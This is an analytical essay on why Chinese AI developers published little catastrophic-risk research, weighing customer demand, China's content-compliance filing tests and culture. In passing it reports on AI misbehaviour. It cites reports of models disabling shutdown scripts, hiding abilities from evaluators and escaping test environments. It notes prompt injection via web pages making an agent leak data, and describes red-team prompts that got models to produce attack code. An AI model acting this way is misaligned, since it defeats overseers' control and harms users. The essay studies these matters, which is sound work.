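Some companies also made promises that outsiders can check. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit on AI in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set risk levels. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

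Zhipu missed the deadline and still had no published framework almost sixteen months later, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, hadn't published one either. Zhipu went public in the meantime, so the lapse did not shut it out of the capital markets. This fits the idea that buyers and investors don't punish such omissions. But no government enforced the promise either, so the episode can't show that Zhipu failed to publish because customers didn't demand it.

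The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China announced the second pledge in December 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the 15 other signatories promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. The pledge set no deadline for publishing a framework and no level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

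The terms are so loose that it is hard to say which companies broke them. DeepSeek's R1 evaluation appears to meet the commitments on testing and openness. DeepSeek later published nothing about V4 in any of the Index's five risk areas, which looks like backsliding, but the pledge never specified which results a company had to publish. The Index's reviewers gave Alibaba and Zhipu a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer objected to giving companies credit for signing, and called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference."

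### How much the silence proves

Companies that signed such pledges may also have tested their models in private. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability evaluations before releases without telling outsiders. The writer thought it less than 20% likely that DeepSeek's tests meet the best current standard. Cruder tests seem more plausible. The post gives no evidence that a reader could check for either the rumour or the estimate.

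A company's silence is stronger evidence that it doesn't test when companies that test usually publish. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that a developer tests in private. If developers who test publish half the time, hearing nothing lowers that probability to 33%. If they publish only one time in ten, it falls only to 47%.

Nobody knows the true rate for Chinese companies. An alarming result is bad advertising, and it could also bring them trouble with regulators at home and with foreign governments that already distrust Chinese models.

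SemiAnalysis's count and the Index also leave out the contents of companies' filings with the Chinese authorities. A company that wants to register a public AI service has to submit a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The article put the number of filings at more than 6,000, including 67 for Alibaba and three for DeepSeek. These documents probably contain little catastrophic-risk research. According to ChinaTalk, they cover the sources of training data, security measures, lists of blocked words, and answers to sensitive questions, most of which is content compliance.

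The Index also favors disclosure practices that developed in the West. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, such as reporting to a G7 process or signing the EU's code of practice for AI models. China does not belong to the G7. Another indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. In the governance domain, three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing.

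Leaving out those two domains gives a rough idea of how much this matters. When the published letter grades are converted to points, Anthropic leads Zhipu by about 2.0 points on average across all six domains and by about 1.65 across the other four, so most of the gap remains. These figures are approximate because the letter grades are rounded and an F can hide a small positive score. Some bias also remains, because the risk-assessment grades depend partly on what companies choose to publish when they launch a model.

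The Future of Life Institute took steps to be fair to Chinese companies. For each domain, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, from binding national laws to drafts and policy speeches. It explained that Chinese companies often follow formally voluntary standards, and that a shortage of public promises may partly reflect a system in which companies deal directly with regulators. It also asked reviewers to grade companies against fixed descriptions rather than rank them against each other.

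This guidance probably helped the Chinese companies in areas where they had rules to follow. It could do little for them on risk assessment because, according to the institute's summary, no binding national rule or technical standard explicitly addressed the dangers of the most advanced models. Reviewers therefore could not cite a legal duty as evidence that companies were doing unpublished risk assessments.

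The correction may even have made the grades too generous for testing the claim about customers. In its advice to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the institute wrote that each company's rating largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment, not independent leadership on safety. A grade that credits a company for obeying the law is a reasonable guide to how safe its products are, but it overstates what the company would have done if only its customers had put pressure on it.

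The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to take companies' official statements as true. Its evidence ends three and a half months before the SemiAnalysis count does, so GLM-5.3's launch assessment is included in the count but not in Zhipu's grade. That assessment is a sign that the record was already changing before Chinese companies adopted broader policies later in the year.

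## The case that customers pay only for product alignment

The simplest explanation for Chinese developers' thin record on catastrophic risk is that nobody was paying them to work on it. A shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy hears about it within days, but it never learns whether the same model could help someone culture a dangerous pathogen.

Markets reward safety when buyers can tell how safe a product is and prefer the safer one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that buyers of AI mostly can't tell. A company buying a complex AI model is in much the same position as airline passengers, who can't inspect an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which products fail is a bad strategy if an early failure might be catastrophic. The people harmed may also not be the buyers, as when a car's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian.

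### A model of the incentive

The private return on a piece of catastrophic-risk research, meaning what the company itself can expect to gain from it, is

$$R = \Delta p \times L \times s$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, $L$ is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and $s$ is the share of that loss the company would bear. The return to society is just $\Delta p \times L$. A company that cares only about profit will turn down any project that costs more than the private return, even if it costs far less than the return to society.

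Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a developer worth \$5 billion could spend \$20 million on testing its next model for help with biological weapons and fixing what it finds. The work would cut the chance of a \$200 billion catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2%. Society's expected gain is 0.001 × \$200 billion, or \$200 million, which is ten times the cost. But even if the catastrophe destroyed the developer, it would lose only \$5 billion, so its own expected gain is 0.001 × \$5 billion, or \$5 million. That is \$15 million less than the work costs. If the developer spent the same \$20 million on preference tuning and made \$30 million of extra profit, it would keep all of it.

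Because the developer can lose only so much, its expected gain from the project stays at \$5 million even if the catastrophe would cost \$2 trillion, while society's rises to \$2 billion. Askell and colleagues made the general point in a footnote that companies may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if their ability to pay limits their losses.

However, this model predicts that companies will do too little research, which is a weaker conclusion than that they will do none. The table adds a cheaper project and a larger company, again with invented numbers.

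| Project | Cost | Return to society | Return to a \$5 billion company | Return to a \$50 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing and fixes (risk falls by 0.1 percentage points) | \$20 million | \$200 million | \$5 million | \$50 million |
| Basic test (risk falls by 0.01 percentage points) | \$0.2 million | \$20 million | \$0.5 million | \$5 million |

The smaller company would run only the basic test, while the larger one would also do the full project. Zhipu was worth about \$66 billion in September 2026, so on these numbers financial self-interest alone should have led it to test quite thoroughly.

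The demand explanation could still be right if the numbers are wrong in certain ways. A company might escape most of the loss because nobody could prove its model was involved. If investigators could trace only one catastrophe in ten to the model behind it, the company returns in the table would all fall by nine tenths. The larger company would then drop the full project, and the smaller one would drop the basic test too. Managers may also have believed that their models added almost nothing to the danger, which would make $\Delta p$ tiny. But in that case, distance from the frontier would be much of the explanation.

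The table also overstates the financial pressure from customers, because it includes every way a catastrophe could cost the company money, such as lawsuits and a government shutdown. The claim about demand concerns only the money lost when customers leave.

### Who has made the argument

Most published versions of this argument are about AI companies in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes a market failure in which many harms fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to pay to prevent them. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. The 2025 edition drew on economic theory and studies of other industries to argue that companies in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety when a product is expensive to develop, cheap to copy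 and more valuable the more people use it. The same tends to happen when the harm comes long after the decision. AI fits that description well, but the 2025 edition acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) comes closer to the strong form. It calls catastrophic risks particularly neglected and says competing AI companies largely plan to deal with these risks when they reach them. Askell and colleagues were more cautious. They often treated companies as if only profit mattered, but called this a worst case and did not find it plausible, because companies consist of people who may care how their products affect others.

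A published version of the whole argument that uses Chinese companies as its evidence is hard to find, and may not exist. The closest is Nathan Labenz's account of a July 2026 trip to China on the podcast Cognitive Revolution. He got the impression that established companies such as Alibaba and the payments firm Ant Group were more inclined to do safety work than start-ups racing to catch up, perhaps because they had "more to lose." This fits the model, in which a company with more at stake gains more from preventing a disaster. But Labenz could not determine the cause, and also suggested that big companies could more easily afford the work or were more eager to keep the government's approval. The pattern is not especially clear in the public record, since Alibaba and Zhipu got almost identical overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades.

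Other close observers of Chinese developers emphasise different causes. Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading developers in spring 2026, wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that few of their researchers had developed opinions on long-term social risks. He attributed this to their education and to a system that discourages debate about how society should change. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, writing in late 2025, blamed weak safeguards on the growth targets of companies and provincial governments and on Beijing's strategic goals. Company growth targets overlap with commercial pressure, but neither writer argued that safeguards were missing because customers didn't ask for them.

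### Pleasing customers and reducing danger

Preference tuning is the usual example of alignment work that sells, although some of the people who developed it were worried about catastrophe. Between 2017 and 2020, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference tuning that uses people's judgments, as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he responded to the charge that this work had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous progress. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He wrote that it was becoming more important, but that this also made it more likely that companies would have developed it anyway.

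A commenter on Christiano's post found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without the method, and called it "economically unviable." Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to its convenient chat format and to the public not having known how good language models had become. The Sydney example is weak evidence because it rested on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. By 2025, though, all four Chinese companies were using some form of preference tuning in their products, as the weak form of the claim predicts.

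Christiano also warned against treating progress in preference tuning as progress in alignment. Preference tuning can remove behavior that looks bad, but some bad behavior looks fine. Customers have trouble recognizing such behavior, so their feedback to developers is mostly about how behavior looks.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of about two dozen chat models. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests, all scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings matched, and −100% would mean one was the reverse of the other.

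More capable models tended to score higher on two supposed tests of alignment. The correlation between capability and score was 62% on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and 79% on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to judge conversations. But it was −87.5% on a test where models score higher if they lack knowledge useful for biological weapons. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and report better alignment scores while its product became more dangerous.

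Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They name public relations as one motive, especially for companies under public or regulatory pressure. Their results cover models available by 2024 and compare different models rather than tracking what happens when one company spends more on tuning. Still, the results undermine the hope that developers will automatically reduce severe risks by giving customers better products.

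Chinese companies rarely published safety results. If many customers had cared even about the appearance of safety, publishing flattering scores would have been an easy way to attract them.

### Why companies give models away

Companies under commercial pressure have business reasons to release open weights. An article in Fortune (2026) gave tight capital, limited access to powerful chips and a small pool of profits at home as reasons why Chinese companies favoured open models, low costs and foreign markets. A developer in Brazil can try a free model without signing a contract. If the developer builds something with it, other people see the model at work, and their fixes and complaints help the company improve the next version. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes this cycle and counts more than 100,000 models derived from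 Qwen by March 2026.

The money has to come from somewhere else. Alibaba rents out the computers people use to run its models. Companies such as Ant Group and the delivery firm Meituan want a strong model for their own services. According to Interconnects, these companies release a general version to get feedback from outside developers and can keep the versions tuned for their products private.

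Releasing the weights reduces the private return on catastrophic-risk research in two ways. An attacker can run a modified copy on private machines, where the original developer has no logs, which makes it harder to trace the harm and make the company bear its share. Built-in safeguards also protect fewer people because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, others can retrain the model to get round them. Tests before release still help, but mainly if the company is willing to withhold a model that fails them and give up the downloads it wanted from the release.

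Price competition makes safety research harder to fund. Any firm with enough computers can host an open model and sell access to it, if its licence allows. If the developer raises its price to pay for safety research, customers can buy the same model from a host that has no research to pay for. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) described competition within China as brutal and noted that the stock-market listings of Zhipu and MiniMax had added pressure from shareholders.

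The same piece defended open models by arguing that more people can inspect them for flaws and that attackers would still need enormous computing power to run the largest. Both points have some merit, since outside inspection gives the developer free research and few people can run a model with trillions of parameters at home. But a well-funded group can rent the computers, and if inspection finds a flaw after release, the developer can't recall the copies that group already has.

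Some of the harm from a dangerous open model would also fall outside China. Labenz found officials and researchers in China comfortable with open releases partly because they believed the authorities could suppress a dangerous model at home by pressuring cloud providers and removing it from websites. He thought this plausible inside China, but no other government has the same capacity.

The commercial case for openness was already weakening in 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that money to support open development had not appeared and that companies were closing models to earn revenue. This shift offers a way to check the argument that open weights are the main obstacle to testing. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block misuse, and victims can more easily blame it if it doesn't. If the argument is right, companies should test more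 when they close their models, even without a new law.

### Security, agents and lawsuits

Much of the security that business customers ask for protects themselves. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* describes widespread mistrust among Chinese businesses over data security. American buyers have similar worries about Chinese models. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China specialist Samm Sacks argues that the important question is who owns and operates the server. A buyer worried about its data can download the weights and run the model on its own machines. That protects the buyer but leaves the developer knowing even less about how people use the model.

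A bank might also fear that criminals will use a model to attack its systems. Refusing to buy the model would not protect the bank, because the criminals could still get it. A boycott would work only if enough buyers joined to change the developer's behavior, and each bank would rather leave the inconvenience to the others.

Agents are a better example of customers paying to reduce a severe risk. A firm that lets an agent move money or change its production systems is directly harmed when the agent ignores instructions, so it has good reason to pay for better control. Research on controlling such agents may also apply to more dangerous systems, as might DeepSeek's work on preventing agents from cheating.

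*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the market for this sort of protection. One developer sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of mistakes, and both they and the developer can pay for extra safety training. An agency with fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates with the agencies don't capture the full benefit of its safety training.

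In this model, the developer can underinvest even though all the accidents hurt paying customers. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, where much of the loss would fall on people outside the market. The result supports the weak form of the claim, though demand may fund less product alignment than would benefit customers. It is not direct evidence for or against the strong form.

The strong form of the claim seems most convincing for biological weapons, where a customer gains little from the developer's testing beyond the protection everyone else gets. It seems weakest for loss of control, at least while failures are noticeable and small enough for customers to survive.

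Lawsuits could shift some losses back to the company, which would raise $s$. But a court can't collect more than a bankrupt company has, and foreign victims may struggle to collect anything from a developer whose assets are in China. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes mandatory insurance as a remedy, which would make developers pay for some of the risk in advance. Insurers would then set minimum safeguards to limit their own losses. Lawsuits and mandatory insurance might work well, but the pressure would come from the law rather than from customers.

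A disaster at one company could also hurt the whole industry, for example through a government crackdown. This can weaken a company's incentive to be careful, because it would pay the full cost of its precautions and a rival's mistake could still put it out of business. In the model in *Both eyes open* (2023), shared losses of this kind make disasters more likely and widen the range of conditions in which companies' interests conflict with society's.

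### What would refute the strong form

A single clear counterexample would refute the strong form of the claim. The best place to look for one is work that mainly protects people other than the customer, such as testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. A large buyer might require such a test in a contract, or a developer might start testing after losing a sale because it had not done so. It would also be good evidence against the claim if customers consistently paid more for a model with published weapons tests than for an equally capable and reliable one without them.

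The buyer's reason matters too. A bank that demands a test because its regulator requires one is passing on a legal duty, and a developer that tests a model to get permission to sell it is responding to the government. People who defend the strong form of the claim also have to say in advance which work counts as product alignment. If they reclassify any research that customers turn out to want, no evidence could prove them wrong.

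Evidence from outside China can weaken the demand explanation without refuting its strong form. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave failing overall grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. That is roughly what one would expect if commercial pressure had similar effects everywhere. If other Western companies with the same kinds of customers did much more catastrophic-risk research than Chinese ones, customers' indifference could not explain the difference. But those Western companies might still have done the research for reasons other than customer demand. Checking this would require sales contracts and buyers' security questionnaires, which companies rarely publish.

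## The case that regulation set the priorities

Chinese developers faced detailed written requirements from officials as well as demands from customers. Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the mainland public has had to test it for political, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful answers and report the results to the government. If companies were simply working to pass these tests, customer demand may have had little to do with their record up to mid-2026.

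### From the rules to the launch

The main binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other central government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover any service that generates text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, including services that other firms access through an API. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

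The first duties of a start-up preparing to launch a chatbot in Shanghai concern content. The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values," which rules out incitement to subversion, separatism and harm to the nation's image, as well as terrorism, obscenity and false information. The company must also guard against discrimination, respect copyright and privacy, and work to make the answers more accurate.

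The start-up then needs a security assessment, which the Interim Measures require for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. That description is broad enough to include a general chatbot. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explains how to do the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The start-up can assess itself or hire an outside firm. For each requirement, the assessor records whether the service conforms and attaches evidence. If the start-up assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal affairs sign the report.

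Next, the start-up files the service with the CAC. It submits its keyword list and test questions with the paperwork, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reported that 796 generative AI services had completed filing by 28 February 2026. Another 481 applications had completed a separate registration, which local offices handle for products that use an already filed model through an API. ChinaTalk's figure of more than 6,000 filings probably includes other kinds of algorithm, such as recommendation systems.

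The obligations continue after launch. When the start-up finds an illegal answer, it has to stop the chatbot from generating it, correct the model through further training and report it. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, keep records of the violations and report them. TC260's 2024 document called for measures such as suspending users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Officials can inspect the service and ask about its training data and algorithms. If the start-up refuses to correct a violation, they can order it to suspend the service.

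Some of this could help against severe misuse. A company that watches for illegal requests has a better chance of noticing someone who keeps asking about pathogens. But the monitoring does not cover downloaded copies of a model.

### Thirty-one risks

In April 2025, the government turned TC260's document into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect that November. Both versions list 31 risks in five categories and set a minimum number of test questions for each.

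| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, home region, age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 140 |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

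The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank needs at least 2,000, so the company decides how to allocate the other 870. It should refresh the bank every month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week.

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, drawn from the first two categories. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as gender and health. A company therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which takes more work than making a list of blocked words. A model that refuses everything about China would fail.

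The reliability category differs from the others because it treats an answer as a safety problem even if its only fault is that it doesn't help the user. Both documents also require companies to make answers more accurate and helpful. Chinese regulators were therefore asking for ordinary product quality as well as political compliance.

### Passing and failing

To test the finished model, the start-up draws 1,000 questions at random from the main bank and 300 from each of the refusal banks. It checks the 1,000 answers by hand and repeats the check with software. These invented results are for three versions of the same chatbot.

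| Test | Pass mark | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 925 | 931 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 291 | 279 | 288 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 24 | 11 | 12 |
| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first version fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. The engineers loosen it, but the second version answers too many forbidden questions. More training fixes both faults. Luck can also matter near the limit. A model that wrongly refuses 4% of questions on average would still exceed 15 refusals in about one sample in seven, although a company that tests itself could draw another sample.

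Under the 2024 document, a service that fell short in one test was found overall to meet the requirements only in part, and the company had to describe how it planned to fix the problem.

The 90% pass mark lets a model give an unacceptable answer one time in ten. That may be reasonable for clumsy remarks about people from a particular province, where each bad answer does limited harm. It would be a strange rule for weapons, since a single complete answer might be all someone needs. Like DeepSeek's benchmarks for R1, these tests measure a model's willingness to answer, not its knowledge.

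TC260's 2024 document did mention severe dangers. In a general passage, the committee told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. But it set no questions or pass mark for these dangers, whereas companies were told to write 50 questions about regional discrimination. The national standard dropped the passage, as AI Safety in China pointed out.

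The national standard is formally a recommendation. The 90% pass mark is in its main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an annex that is only for reference. Companies treat the standard as compulsory anyway, according to AI Safety in China, because they need the test materials to file. But the standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought fierce competition and rapid releases might make the stricter requirements hard to enforce.

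### What the rules did to the models

In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project put politically sensitive questions to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a large Qwen3 model and an updated version of R1. He asked in English for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. GLM-4.5 and R1 named none and praised the government's efforts to protect the cultures of all ethnic groups. Qwen3 suggested a few but also recommended government-sponsored activities. When Colville asked about democratisation in Taiwan, GLM-4.5 denied that any such process existed.

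Colville used R1 through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so the evasive answer most likely came from the weights rather than from DeepSeek's own filter. The standards give companies a reason to train compliance into the weights, because the pass mark applies to a model's output before any further processing. A company that relied on blocking bad answers after the model had produced them would fail the standards as written. Someone in Brazil who downloads the weights therefore gets the political training too.

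The standards also require test questions in every language a service supports, which may be why the evasions appear in English. But a few English questions can't show how much language matters, or how much stricter a company's own service is than its downloadable model. A researcher could measure both by asking the company's app and a private copy of the weights the same questions in Chinese and English. Evasive answers would have to be counted along with refusals, since a company can satisfy the must-answer test by teaching a model to recite the official position.

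In June 2026, CNAS concluded that alignment with Communist Party ideology was deepening with every new model, which is a stronger claim than Colville's evidence supports. CNAS is not a neutral judge, but if it is right, the trend is hard to explain by customer demand, because companies such as Moonshot were selling more abroad and a software firm in Jakarta gains nothing from a model that avoids talking about Taiwan.

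Reasoning models gave Chinese testers a new problem, because a model can work through forbidden material before giving an acceptable answer. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry, tested the full-size R1 with Ant Group and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT called this a new type of content risk. DeepSeek had partly anticipated it, since its harmlessness reward covered R1's reasoning as well as its answers. The 6% is hard to interpret without the list of questions, since the same rate would be very high for requests about everyday topics and rather low for questions about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square.

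CAICT's tests of coding models are better evidence that companies prepared for particular tests. In July 2025, CAICT released safety ratings for nine open models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 models high risk and nine medium risk. AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that the models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attack prompts.

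The same companies' chatbots should refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because CAICT used prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and the filing tests don't have to. CAICT also included no Western models, which might have done just as badly. Still, if developers had trained their models mainly to pass a test about content, we would expect the models to be weak at resisting requests for malware.

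### Officials look further

In a November 2025 report, CAICT itself observed that foreign evaluations tended to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrated on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It also gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, reasoning that it would be very severe but was unlikely to happen soon.

TC260 had meanwhile been writing broader guidance. It published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a "toolbox" rather than a new law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open models, alongside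 the Party's usual attention to information content.

In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark. Companies choose whether to enter their models, and CAICT usually publishes the results without names. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects. According to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

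TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks, and TC260's priorities for 2026 included agent safety. Officials had a practical reason to worry about agents by then. OpenClaw, an agent program, had spread rapidly in China, and the national cybersecurity team had warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data.

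Not every official body moved in this direction. In July 2026, another centre led by the industry ministry began building its own safety benchmark. It had six dimensions, starting with content safety and value alignment, and again covered 31 risks in five categories (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is very different from the filing tests. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators and broke out of test environments into real systems. TC260 warns that AI may improve itself at a speed and in directions people cannot foresee or control, and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. It also acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and that the developer can't repair every copy.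 But the committee still names innovation and development as the first priority.

A company can ignore much of this without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the new framework was not mandatory but that regulators might use it as a benchmark. The table separates what companies had to do from what officials advised.

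| Document | Date | Legal force | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Binding | No specific tests |
| TC260's basic requirements | February 2024 | Technical guidance for filing | A general warning with no test |
| National standard | In force November 2025 | Recommended, but companies treat it as required | Warning removed |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | Voluntary | Deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse |
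| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Discussed at length |

Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who advises on Chinese AI policy, gave a similar account of the rules for frontier AI. According to ChinAI, she explained that they don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

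The state can impose binding tests when it wants to. Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a humanlike service, and another when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no comparable rule for the dangers of the most advanced models.

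### Where law and demand overlap

A company that can't file its chatbot can't legally offer it to the mainland public, so spending on content compliance also supports sales. The law also shapes what business customers ask for. Under TC260's 2024 document, a firm that builds a public service on another company's model must choose one that the developer has filed, so its request for a filed model isn't evidence that customers want safety.

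Regulators also require accurate and helpful answers, which customers would pay for anyway, so most of the product alignment in China could have come from either source. Political filtering is the clearest effect of regulation, because few users would pay extra for it. Some of the product alignment that the weak form of the claim credits to customers therefore came from regulation.

The companies helped write the tests as well as prepare for them. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud were among the organisations that drafted the 2024 document, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax worked on the national standard. Colville counted ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 safety pledge among the contributors to the standards. A developer on the committee could have pushed for questions on pathogens or argued against them. The published lists of drafters don't show who wanted to remove the passage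 on severe risks, or why.

### Did compliance crowd out other research?

Rules that require content tests explain why companies ran those tests, but not why the same companies published so little on weapons or loss of control, since the rules didn't prevent them from doing both. For regulation to explain that gap, compliance must also have used up money or people that would otherwise have gone into catastrophic-risk research.

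Money is unlikely to have been the problem. In one round of testing, a company checks 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions by hand. At two minutes each, those 5,600 checks would take one person about 187 hours, or less than five weeks. This estimate leaves out writing the questions, filtering the rest of the data, retraining the model, waiting for approval and any testing in additional languages. But even twenty times the labour would be a small expense for a company that can raise billions of yuan.

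The requirements for training examples are modest too. A companion standard from 2025 requires companies to fine-tune on at least 200 examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in all. DeepSeek had already used 106,000 labelled responses to train R1's safety reward model. According to AI Safety in China, an earlier draft of the standard would have required safety examples to make up 30% of all annotations, but the final version reduced that to 3%. The argument about crowding out would be much stronger if regulators had kept the 30% requirement.

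A shortage of safety staff is a more plausible explanation. A developer with three safety specialists may have kept all three busy with keyword lists and filing reports. Companies don't publish how their safety staff spend their time, so this is a guess.

Compliance could also have narrowed what managers thought safety was. Once a model had passed the official tests, a manager could tell the board that it was safe and move on. The abandoned passage in the 2024 document offers some support for this. For more than a year, TC260 told companies in its guidance to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons but gave them nothing to measure, and Chinese developers published almost no results on those subjects at launch. They seem to have worked on the subjects officials tested and neglected these. But customers weren't known to be asking for weapons tests either, so the episode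 doesn't favour regulation over demand as an explanation.

### Business outside the rules

The Interim Measures did not cover a large part of the developers' business. They exempt services not offered to the public, such as a model that Zhipu installs on a customer's servers for internal use only, and services for users abroad. If compliance had been the main obstacle to research on severe risks, one might expect more such research in these parts of the business, but there is no sign of it in the public record.

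A serious weakness of this comparison is that developers usually train one model and sell it everywhere. A test for biological risk would cover the same model in Beijing and Brazil, so there is no separate foreign safety programme to examine. Political training reaches users outside China for the same reason. Making a second version costs money, and most people who use a model to write code will never notice the difference.

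A company that made separate Chinese and foreign versions would provide much better evidence. If it removed the political training from the foreign version, that would show it had done the content work for the Chinese authorities. If it added weapons tests for foreign buyers, the next question would be whether the buyers or a foreign government had asked for them.

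## The case that founders, funders and research communities made the difference

A company can test its models for weapons knowledge even if no customer or regulator asks, as long as someone with authority there wants the tests. People who think Chinese companies lacked such a person often blame "culture," which can mean at least three things: that people in China worry less about technology, that the founders of Chinese AI companies had other priorities, or that China had too few safety researchers and too little money to pay them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a founder may worry about AI even if most people in the country don't, and one such founder may be enough to change a company.

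### National attitudes

The polling firm Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." In 2024, 83% agreed in China and 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and well-off than the country's population as a whole, but that is unlikely to account for a 44-point gap.

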